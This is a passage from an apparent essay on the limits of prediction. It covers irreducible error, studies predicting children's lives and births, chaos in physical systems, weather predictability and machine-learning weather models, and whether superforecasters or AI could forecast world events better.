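The term E[Var(Y | X)] is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. A predictor that uses only the records must give all of these people the same forecast, and the best such forecast is their average outcome. The remaining term, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, measures how far the forecasts are from those averages. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two terms add up to the earlier formula for the Brier score, averaged over everyone.

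In the clinic, the irreducible error is 0.09 before the test and about 0.055 with it. With a biopsy that was always right, the error would be zero. The patients are the same in each case, and only the data available to the predictor change. Irreducible error is therefore a property of the prediction task, which includes the outcome, the data and the time between them.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, complain that researchers often call an outcome unpredictable when it is only hard to predict from present data. They reserve the word "aleatoric" for error that would remain even with a perfect model and perfect measurements of every relevant fact. Predictability also depends on how the question is framed. They expect it to be easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when, and how a person will vote at the next election than three elections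 later.

### Predicting children's lives

The best-known attempt to find the limit of prediction for human lives used a study of children born around 2000 in large US cities. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes, in five rounds up to the age of nine. By 2017 they had also collected a sixth round, at age 15, but outsiders could not yet see it. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used that round to run a contest that year, the Fragile Families Challenge, which they reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Entrants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families and had to predict six things about age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could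 see the answers for half the families, and the organisers held back the rest for scoring.

None of the 160 teams predicted well. On the R² scale, where 0 is no better than guessing the average for every family and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The best entries were also only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and marital status at the birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

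*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that the scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare with one another because some outcomes were much more common than others. In the training data, 23% of caregivers had taken part in job training, but only 6% of families had been through an eviction. This problem affects the ranking of the six outcomes more than the general finding.

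The teams had used many different methods, yet even their most dissimilar predictions were closer to each other than the best ones were to the truth. The predictions tended to fail for the same families, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, suggested that either luck plays a large part in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

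Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, favouring those with children whose grades were far above or below what the best entry had predicted. Some of the prediction errors came from events after the age of nine. The father of a girl they call Bella died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella's schoolwork collapsed. A boy called Charles, who went to school online, spent one term in the basement, where he often played video games, and the survey happened to ask about that term. His grade average was 1.75 on a four-point scale instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

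In other cases the relevant facts were already there by age nine, but the survey had missed them or recorded them crudely. Lola did much better than predicted. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, but the survey had no record of this. Hennessey had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available, but their relationship was violent. She ended up failing a grade.

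Stories collected afterwards are weak evidence about causes. Almost any life contains a dramatic event that could explain a bad term, and 40 interviews cannot show how much of the error each kind of cause produced. But the interviews make it hard to believe that a cleverer algorithm would have been enough to predict these outcomes well. A forecaster who saw Bella's record when she was nine could not have known that her father would die. A forecaster who checked again when she was 14 might have known, and would have had a different task with less irreducible error.

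Lundberg and colleagues also explain why adding data may help less than expected. Recording more about each child lowers the irreducible error, but it also gives an algorithm more patterns to consider. A model with an effect for each of 1,000 variables and each pair of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the training data included known grades for only 2,121 children. Adding more children would lower the learning error but not the irreducible error.

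### Richer records and newer models

Researchers next tried records of whole populations. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used Danish registers that list the diagnoses, jobs, incomes and addresses of about six million people, day by day, from 2008 to 2015. They turned each life into a string of events, somewhat like a text, and used these to train life2vec, a model with the type of neural network that underlies language models. Life2vec then estimated which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the other methods they tried.

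Savcisens and colleagues contrast this with the Fragile Families result and conclude that accurate predictions of individual lives are possible, but their results support a narrower claim. Life2vec predicted deaths over four years from medical and other records, while entrants in the Challenge predicted school grades and family troubles six years after a survey. A high score on the first task does not show that the second was easier than it looked, and life2vec's score of 0.41 is not close to perfect.

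*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that a better model can help, because the methods it was compared with had the same data. The paper describes a large language model further trained on the lives of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. The researchers cut each person's record off at a random point and had the model predict what would happen next. It predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%, so its advantage was mainly in predicting when events would happen. Some of the gain probably came from the enormous amount of text that the language model had already been trained on, which is a form of evidence about how lives usually go.

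*Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment.

The most thorough recent test was less encouraging. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Everyone could use a detailed survey, with 987 people whose outcomes were available for training. A smaller group also used government registers on about four million people. Predictions were scored by F1, which combines the share of new parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1. The best scores were 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the registers, both from ensembles of decision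 trees, a well-established method. A version of life2vec and a language model trained on life histories both scored 0.57 on the registers.

Births were more common in the survey sample than in the other sample. But when Sivak and colleagues compared the best models on the same people, the model trained on data from four million people still did worse. The registers didn't include people's plans, which the survey had asked about. Predictions from a single survey question, whether and when someone intended to have a child, scored 0.64, and most entries in the survey contest failed to beat that.

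### When accuracy stops improving

The Dutch predictions seem to have reached a limit in accuracy. Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people barely improved it. Very different methods reached similar scores, and combining the entries did not help. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents.

None of this proves that the remaining error is irreducible, even on the data given. Methods can agree because they share a weakness, as the established methods did on the timing of events in the German survey. A curve that flattens as more people are added doesn't show what would happen if more facts about each person were added. In Young's example of the hidden bit, only looking in a different place helped. Sivak and colleagues found a modest gain from looking elsewhere when they added the register model's predictions to the survey model. The score rose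 from 0.63 to 0.68 for the people they could link, although the test group was too small to be certain of the size of the gain.

Yan and Rahal draw the strongest conclusion, that researchers can never know they have reached the limit of prediction, because nobody knows what data it will be possible to collect or how good algorithms will become. The same problem applies to the claim by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that trained people are already near the limit in geopolitical forecasting.

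A plateau in predictive accuracy can still be evidence of a limit to prediction, and the evidence is stronger when the data are abundant. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million Twitter posts by 51 million users to try to predict how often people would pass on a link that someone had posted. Knowing what the link was about hardly helped. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48, for posts with complete data, and how often people had passed on the same user's earlier posts predicted the outcome nearly as well as all the other variables together. They inferred that much of the remaining variation was chance. But they acknowledged that someone might still find a better variable or method, and their own score was well above the 0.34 of an earlier study.

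Martin and colleagues predicted a link's spread using only facts available before it appeared. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) starts later, when some people have already shared an item, and predicts how much further it will spread, with strong results. The early spread is new evidence, so the irreducible error is lower. Martin and colleagues call this peeking, and compare it to predicting a film's total earnings after its opening weekend. Such a prediction can help a studio decide where to advertise, but it comes too late to help choose which film to make.

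### Running the same world again

If we could restart the world from the same point many times, the spread of the results would show how much error remains for a predictor that knows the starting point, and we wouldn't need to find the best algorithm first. Ordinary data with thousands of variables don't allow this comparison. In the Fragile Families data, for example, no two children had identical records.

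*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, reports an experiment run on a website now known as Music Lab. The site offered 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers, 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors chose what to download without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest were assigned at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

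A song's share of the downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the visitors who had chosen alone. The differences grew when the experimenters made other people's choices more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A music executive with perfect knowledge of the songs and of teenage taste could not have predicted all the hits.

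An experiment like Music Lab measures the prediction error that remains when researchers hold certain things fixed, in this case the songs and the kind of visitor. The individual visitors differed from world to world, so a predictor that knew each person's taste and order of arrival might have done better. In practice nobody has that knowledge, so the result is a good estimate of the limit for any forecaster in a realistic position.

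Simulations can hold more factors fixed, but they rely on a model of the world. Martin and colleagues built an artificial network of seven million users and let posts spread through it like an infection. They ran each combination of starting user and infectiousness 1,000 times, for eight billion runs in all. When every post was equally infectious, a predictor that knew the starting user and the infectiousness exactly could reach an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% around a typical level, that figure fell to 0.60, because the more infectious posts spread very far on some runs and hardly at all on others. Small measurement errors also lowered the score. In one setting, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%. If real posts behave like this, the R² of 0.48 that Martin and colleagues achieved on Twitter may be close to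 the best anyone could do before a post appears. But they describe their model as a drastic simplification, so the exact ceilings should carry little weight.

Sivak and colleagues simulated births in a similar way. They gave every person in an artificial population a firm intention and let only biology vary, through the month of conception, lost pregnancies and failed contraception. A predictor given everyone's age, partner and intention would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey task, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real score was 0.76. Some of that gap must also be due to chance, since real people change their minds and lose partners or jobs. But genes and environment may explain part of what the simulation treats as chance. A forecaster could use this only with facts such as the state of a woman's body in each monthly cycle, and Sivak and colleagues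 doubt that anyone will ever have them.

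## Chance and chaos in physical systems

Some of what Sivak and colleagues treated as chance may have causes that nobody has measured. Physics offers clearer cases of unpredictability. On the standard interpretation of quantum theory, some events are random no matter what anyone measures. Chaotic systems follow fixed laws but are still hard to forecast, because small errors in the forecaster's knowledge of their starting state grow over time.

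### Quantum chance

Technetium-99m, a radioactive substance that hospitals use for medical scans, has a half-life of about six hours, so each atom has a 50% chance of decaying in that time. Physicists know of no difference between an atom that will decay within a minute and one that will last until tomorrow, and on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics there is none. A forecaster therefore has one bit of uncertainty about whether a given atom will decay in the next six hours, and no evidence would reduce it.

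Physicists disagree about what lies behind the probabilities, but a forecaster who accepted any of the accounts described here would still say 50%. In a theory David Bohm published in 1952, particles have exact positions and follow fixed laws, but nobody can learn the positions well enough to improve on the quantum probabilities. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe. An observer still cannot predict which outcome they will see, and AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, thinks even a superintelligence probably couldn't.

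Chance in single atoms usually averages out in large objects. In a sample of a trillion technetium-99m atoms, the number that decay in six hours will typically be within about one part in a million of half a trillion. Quantum chance affects larger things only if something magnifies it. A Geiger counter does this when it clicks in response to a single decay, and chaos can do it too.

### How chaos limits a forecast

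In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially on average. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting point with an error of δ, and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is δe^(λt). If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful until the time T at which the error reaches that size:

δe^(λT) = Δ, so T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Dividing the initial error δ by ten adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the prediction horizon. The twentieth tenfold gain in precision adds the same amount of time as the first, although it is usually far harder to achieve.

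Guinn's *Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives an example in which each number is the square of the previous one minus 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the sequence runs −1.65, 0.82, −1.22, and never settles into a repeating pattern. Guinn treats the numbers as an object's position in metres, with one step each second. An initial error of a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, ruins the forecast after 49 steps. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely extends the forecast to 74 steps. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore adds about four steps, which corresponds to an error growth rate λ of about 0.55 per step. Even a measurement accurate to about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect their present theories to fail, would extend the forecast to only about 154 steps.

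The same result holds when information is measured in bits. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely gives 3.3 more bits of information about it, and at this growth rate each step loses about 0.8 of a bit. After enough steps, the measurement no longer helps predict the system's state.

Errors grow at enormously different rates in different chaotic systems. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the slow churning of rock in the earth's mantle may be chaotic, but errors there probably take at least 100,000 years to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. In chaotic networks of neurons, this typically takes less than a second. So forecasts of a chaotic system aren't necessarily short.

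Pinball is a case where one can calculate the growth rate with school geometry. AI Impacts considers a flat, frictionless table with three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, and gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. Suppose a player is slightly unsure of the ball's path, so that it might hit the first disk at either of two points a small distance apart. The calculation has three steps:

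1. The disk is curved, so its surface faces a slightly different way at the two points. If the possible paths are a distance db apart, the angles differ by at least db/R.
2. A bounce doubles this difference, so the two paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2db/R to each other.
3. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the paths are at least 2L/R × db apart.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres within 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk would miss it. A player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball after three or four bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely would let the player predict fewer than nine more bounces.

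### From atoms to visible events

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely the ball can be aimed, because fixing its position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. For a ball weighing 80 grams, a rough calculation puts the smallest possible error at about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. That is ten million times smaller than the width of an atom, which AI Impacts wrongly treats as the fundamental limit. By the horizon formula, the extra precision extends the forecast by only about ten bounces, so quantum uncertainty alone would still make the ball's path unpredictable after about 22 bounces. On a real table, the vibration of the atoms in the ball and the disks would ruin the forecast sooner.

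Quantum theory does not make the ball's path more predictable. It describes the ball as starting in a small packet of possible positions. The centre of the packet follows the ordinary path, while its width grows at the same rate as the error did before. Eventually the packet covers the whole table. The theory then gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place, and where it is found is as much a matter of chance as when an atom decays.

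Chaos can therefore turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty. For the first few bounces, a better measurement would improve the forecast. Further ahead, the forecast would require more precision than quantum theory allows any predictor to have. Guinn suggests that this may rule out accurate forecasts of human-scale events beyond a few minutes, hours or days. But this limit applies only when atomic-scale errors grow quickly enough to affect the event. Astronomers can predict eclipses of the sun and moon centuries ahead because errors in the predicted orbits of the earth and moon grow slowly.

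A forecaster who knew the starting point and the laws exactly could still fail to finish the calculation in time. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its result than to follow every step. His best-known example is Rule 30, which colours each cell in a row black or white according to the three cells above it. Wolfram suspects that there is no quick way to find the colour of the middle cell in the billionth row. This uncertainty is epistemic, because enough computation would remove it. A computer that goes through the steps faster than the process itself can still predict the result.

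### The limit on weather forecasts

People have worked harder to predict the weather than any other chaotic system, and their forecasts have steadily improved. Forecasters usually count a forecast as useful as long as its predicted departures from the seasonal average have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that, by this standard, the best forecasts were useful up to about seven days ahead in the late 1980s and about ten days ahead by 2018, a gain of about a day per decade.

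In the horizon formula, a small enough δ makes T as long as one likes. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts do have a limit, because small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. In his model, forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns, however small the initial error.

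Lecture slides from ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, give a simple version of the argument. Errors spread from small swirls of air to larger ones. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz studied, each doubling in size takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before. Suppose the last doubling, up to the size of a large storm system, takes five days. The doubling before it takes 3.15 days, the one before that 1.98, and so on back to the smallest swirls:

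5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … ≈ 13.5 days

The five days are only an illustration, but the sum is finite for any starting figure. Observing smaller and smaller swirls therefore adds less and less time. If small swirls had much less energy relative to large ones, the earlier doublings would take at least as long as the later ones, and the sum would have no limit.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this limit with ECMWF's forecasting model. They ran sets of ten forecasts whose starting conditions differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, and other sets with differences a tenth as large. After 10 to 12 days, the forecasts in the first sets were as different from each other as random days in the same season. With the smaller differences, this took 14 or 15 days. One of these nearly identical runs produced a 15-day forecast for January 2016 with extreme cold over most of the United States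 and slightly mild weather in northern Europe, but the cold spell actually occurred in northern Europe.

They described the growth of errors with an equation in which ε is the error as a share of its maximum:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

The α term is ordinary exponential growth. The β term is a constant supply of new error from small, fast events such as thunderstorms. While the error is small, one can ignore the last factor, and the horizon is then

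T = (1/α) ln[(Δ + β/α)/(δ + β/α)]

Adding β to the earlier formula keeps the horizon finite even when δ is reduced to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the initial error by 20% could add one day to the forecast, cutting it by half could add two, and cutting it by 90% could add three to five. Under the earlier formula, the 90% cut would extend the forecast by about ten times as much as the 20% cut. They estimated that any further improvement would add only hours or even minutes.

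The estimate of about two weeks applies to day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes. For features less than 200 kilometres across, the limit was under three days. The study compared forecasts from the same model with one another, so it measures the atmosphere's limit only if errors grow in the model as they do in reality. A pair of runs with a finer American model showed similar error growth, which is some evidence that they do. But Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale starting conditions may often matter more than errors in the smallest swirls. If so, better observations of large weather systems would help more than Lorenz's argument suggests.

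### Weather models that learn from data

Newer forecasting models use machine learning to learn from about 40 years of past weather how one day's weather leads to the next, instead of solving the equations of physics. They forecast more accurately than the best physics-based models for up to ten days and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). They have not yet been shown to extend detailed forecasts far beyond two weeks. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year. Some produced impossible values, some drifted away from a realistic climate, and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

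*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to forecast weather that had already happened. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly compared the forecast with the actual weather and worked backwards through the model to find small changes to the starting conditions that would reduce the error. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, but they lowered the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of more precise runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill until day 33.

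Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search required data on the weather that followed. The runs that kept some skill until day 33 were fitted to 32 days of that weather. Other runs, fitted to only 14 days, beat ordinary forecasts until nearly day 30, but a model that is close to the real weather on day 14 should do well for another week or two anyway.

A good starting point can also exist without contradicting Lorenz's limit, which applies to forecasters who cannot tell the right starting point from others very close to it. Vonich and Hakim reply that GraphCast followed the real weather for a month even though it leaves out small swirls. They think this is easiest to explain if small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

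The new starting conditions reduced the four-day error of a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So the search had probably corrected some real errors in the starting conditions, but it had also compensated for faults in GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim later tested this in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). For each of 36 starting times, they left the starting conditions unchanged and adjusted a small part of GraphCast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. A close fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The error reduction from adjusting the starting conditions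 alone then fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast but rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. They are now less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer limit, because the search may have fitted details of particular weather sequences.

Another objection is that AI models may lack the rapid growth of small errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. Chen and colleagues tested four models that produce many possible forecasts from one starting point. Errors spread realistically to larger scales, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale errors. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single starting date. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models also began with differences between forecasts that were too large to grow much further.

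*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training data, which leave out small, fast events. A version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the rapid growth of small errors. A version with one-hour steps showed something like that growth, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. In a much simpler artificial system, AI models trained only on the slow variables predicted them about seven times more accurately than models trained on all the variables. The slow-variable models had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors that come with them.

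This helps to explain how AI models can forecast so well. It also makes them poor tools for measuring the limit, because errors grow more slowly in them than in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that disagreeing with a physics-based model doesn't prove an AI model wrong, and that scientists may need to reconsider their theories of predictability. For now, the two-week estimate is the better supported one for day-to-day weather, but it depends on models that may be wrong about how errors grow.

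### What stays predictable

When a forecast reaches its horizon, the forecaster can still use historical frequencies. In Guinn's example, nobody can predict the number after 200 steps, but it will certainly be between −2 and 2. Anyone can also run the calculation for long enough to count how often the number is positive. Measuring the starting value more precisely would hardly improve either forecast.

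Averages can be predictable for longer than single events. In CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts*, the climate scientist Judah Cohen describes a system that corrects errors in existing models' forecasts two to six weeks ahead. It can predict whether a week is likely to be colder or wetter than usual, but not whether it will snow on a particular Tuesday. In a forecasting competition, it improved on historical averages by twice as much as a leading model did, though Cohen calls its accuracy modest. ECMWF has also begun experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead, according to its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

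Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaotic system in which even the statistics are hard to predict. In one, the frequencies of different outcomes change unpredictably over time. In the other, the system can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, and a small difference at the start may determine which one. A forecaster who relies on past frequencies in such a system could be badly calibrated without knowing it.

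### From chaos to a ceiling on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson conclude that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in predicting chaotic systems. A superintelligence could build better instruments and run better models, but each tenfold gain in precision would extend the forecast by only the same few steps, bounces or days. Guinn's low estimate of what vastly more computing power could achieve is based partly on the same point. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted at length in Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), makes a similar argument. He argues that uncertainty builds up so quickly that beyond some point more computing power no longer helps, and that this limits how intelligent any decision can be.

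Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that people may be far from them. The horizon formula shows how slowly forecasts improve with precision, not how precise people's measurements already are or how good their models are. A meteorologist in the 1980s could have used the same formula to argue, wrongly, that seven-day forecasts were close to the best possible, when the limit was at least ten days.

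Weather is unusual because scientists have estimated both how far ahead they can forecast it and how far ahead anyone could. If Zhang and colleagues are right, forecasts already reach about two thirds of that limit, and a superintelligence could add perhaps five days. The extra days would be valuable before a hurricane, but weather beyond the limit would remain unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe present forecasts as still quite far from the limit.

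For most other subjects, nobody has a comparable estimate. AI Impacts, which is sympathetic to the argument from chaos, uses games to show how much the room for improvement can vary. In chess, people clearly had a lot of room to improve, because computers have played better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no player of any intelligence can plan far beyond the next few bounces, although skilled players avoid the places where the ball is hardest to predict. The argument that there is little room for improvement depends on most important tasks being like pinball. AI Impacts concedes that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

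A small advantage in prediction can also be very valuable, as it was in the coin game. Guinn points out that a machine able to predict share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

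## Whether better forecasters know more about world events

To study how predictable wars, elections and economies are, researchers have to ask many people for probabilities and score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. They can't rerun world politics from slightly different starting points, as Zhang and colleagues did with a weather model. The scores show who forecasts best, but not how much better anyone could do or, without further work, whether the best forecasters know more or just make fewer mistakes.

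### Experts, amateurs and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large study of this kind. Over nearly two decades he collected about 80,000 probability estimates from 284 specialists in politics and economics, mostly about the next one to five years. The experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields. For changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation from past frequencies. Their accuracy fell as events became more distant, faster for some regions and subjects than for others. The study did not show that they were no better than chance, though many readers took Tetlock's 2005 book on the results, *Expert Political Judgment*, to show that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", as the Long Now Foundation puts it. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that reading in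 *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran four much larger tournaments for five competing university groups. More than 20,000 people made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, according to *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023). One question was whether any country would announce that it intended to leave the eurozone. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. They trained some forecasters in probability, put some into teams, and grouped the most accurate together as superforecasters.

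According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Forecasters do this well if they give higher probabilities to the events that go on to happen. Superforecasters may not know a great deal more than regular forecasters, even though they did as well five times as far ahead. If accuracy declines slowly between two months and ten, a modest gain in accuracy is enough to add 240 days.

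AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than the other volunteers, who were already well above average. The best forecasters were also more open-minded, deliberated for longer, updated their forecasts more, and had training and good teams. Because these advantages came together, the correlation between intelligence and accuracy is a poor guide to how much greater intelligence alone would improve forecasts.

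### Knowledge and steadiness

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to find out where the advantage came from. In their terms, a forecaster has information if the forecasts move with what later happens. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, and noise is scatter in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. They illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads:

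| What the forecaster goes by | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | always 25% | 0.188 |
| A mistaken belief that heads comes up 60% of the time | always 36% | 0.200 |
| The result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| The first toss, and an unrelated toss mistaken for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.250 |

The forecaster in the bottom row has as much useful information as the one above, but scores worse than someone who knows only that the coin is fair. The scores follow from a simple sum:

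expected Brier score = V + bias² + noise − information

V is the variance of the outcome, 0.1875 here. Information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and noise is the remaining variance in the forecasts. For the bottom row, Satopää and colleagues calculate 0.0625 of information and 0.125 of noise, which gives 0.1875 − 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.25.

In the model, a real event happens if all the signals for and against it add up to a positive total. Forecasters see only some of these signals, mix in irrelevant ones, and may lean towards probabilities that are too high or too low. From forecasts of many events, the researchers could estimate how large each of these faults was in a group of forecasters.

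They found that training, teams and the selection of superforecasters all worked mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to reduce bias. A summary in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* adds that training reduced noise slightly and teams reduced it a lot. Teams also had better information in the short term and less bias in the long term. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, writes in *Want better forecasting?* that the superforecasters' greatest advantage was lower noise, though they also had less bias and more or better information.

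So superforecasters are better in good part because their judgment is steadier. Like a better model or more computation, steadier judgment brings forecasts closer to the probabilities that the evidence supports, without adding evidence. It can also make a forecaster less certain, as recalibrating would have done for the rain forecaster in Brier's study. If the forecaster in the bottom row of the table learned to ignore the unrelated toss, the average entropy of the forecasts would rise from zero to half a bit, while the Brier score would fall by half.

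The distinction between noise and information is not clean. In the model's terms, a forecaster who ignores a dramatic but irrelevant news story has less noise, but recognising that the story is irrelevant often takes knowledge of politics. The split also depends on assuming that forecasters don't realise how noisy they are. If they did, they would move their forecasts towards the historical frequency, and their records would look like those of noise-free forecasters with less information. On the model's scale, where 1 is omniscience, a forecaster with 0.4 of information and 0.4 of noise who corrected for the noise would look the same as one with 0.2 of information and no noise.

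Averaging forecasts is an easy way to reduce noise, because independent errors partly cancel. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averages improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also extracted more information. A crowd can therefore forecast better than its members even if none of them learns anything.

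### Forecasts over 25 years

Few people have tested forecasts over decades. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that past exercises were hard to learn from because the forecasts were often too vague to check and rarely came with probabilities.

Tetlock had asked a few such questions as a sideline to his first study. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Other questions were about changes in national borders. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score the answers. Specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On subjects where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range, accuracy fell faster as forecasts extended further ahead. So where experts' knowledge helped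 them forecast the next five years, some of it also helped them forecast much further ahead.

The results also depended on luck, because rare events can change which forecasters look better, even over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

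Part of the skill in such forecasts is arithmetic. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% every year, and the years are independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. People tend to underestimate how quickly risks add up. A forecaster who gives a country a 10% chance of getting nuclear weapons within five years and 12% within 25 implies a risk of only about 2% over the last 20 years. Anyone can correct this mistake without learning anything about the country.

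Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters what they call a sporting chance, and did not expect anyone to name the US president 25 years ahead. They list many faults in their study, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise and forecasters who had little time to think. The study is good evidence that some long-range forecasts can be better than uninformed guesses, but it gives only a weak indication of how many are.

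### A prediction about the limit

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that human limitations matter enough in only a few real-world tasks for AI to far surpass people, as it has in chess. They don't expect forecasting to be one of those tasks, because the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who disagrees with them on most things, quotes the prediction in his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* and says he has found no decisive refutation of it.

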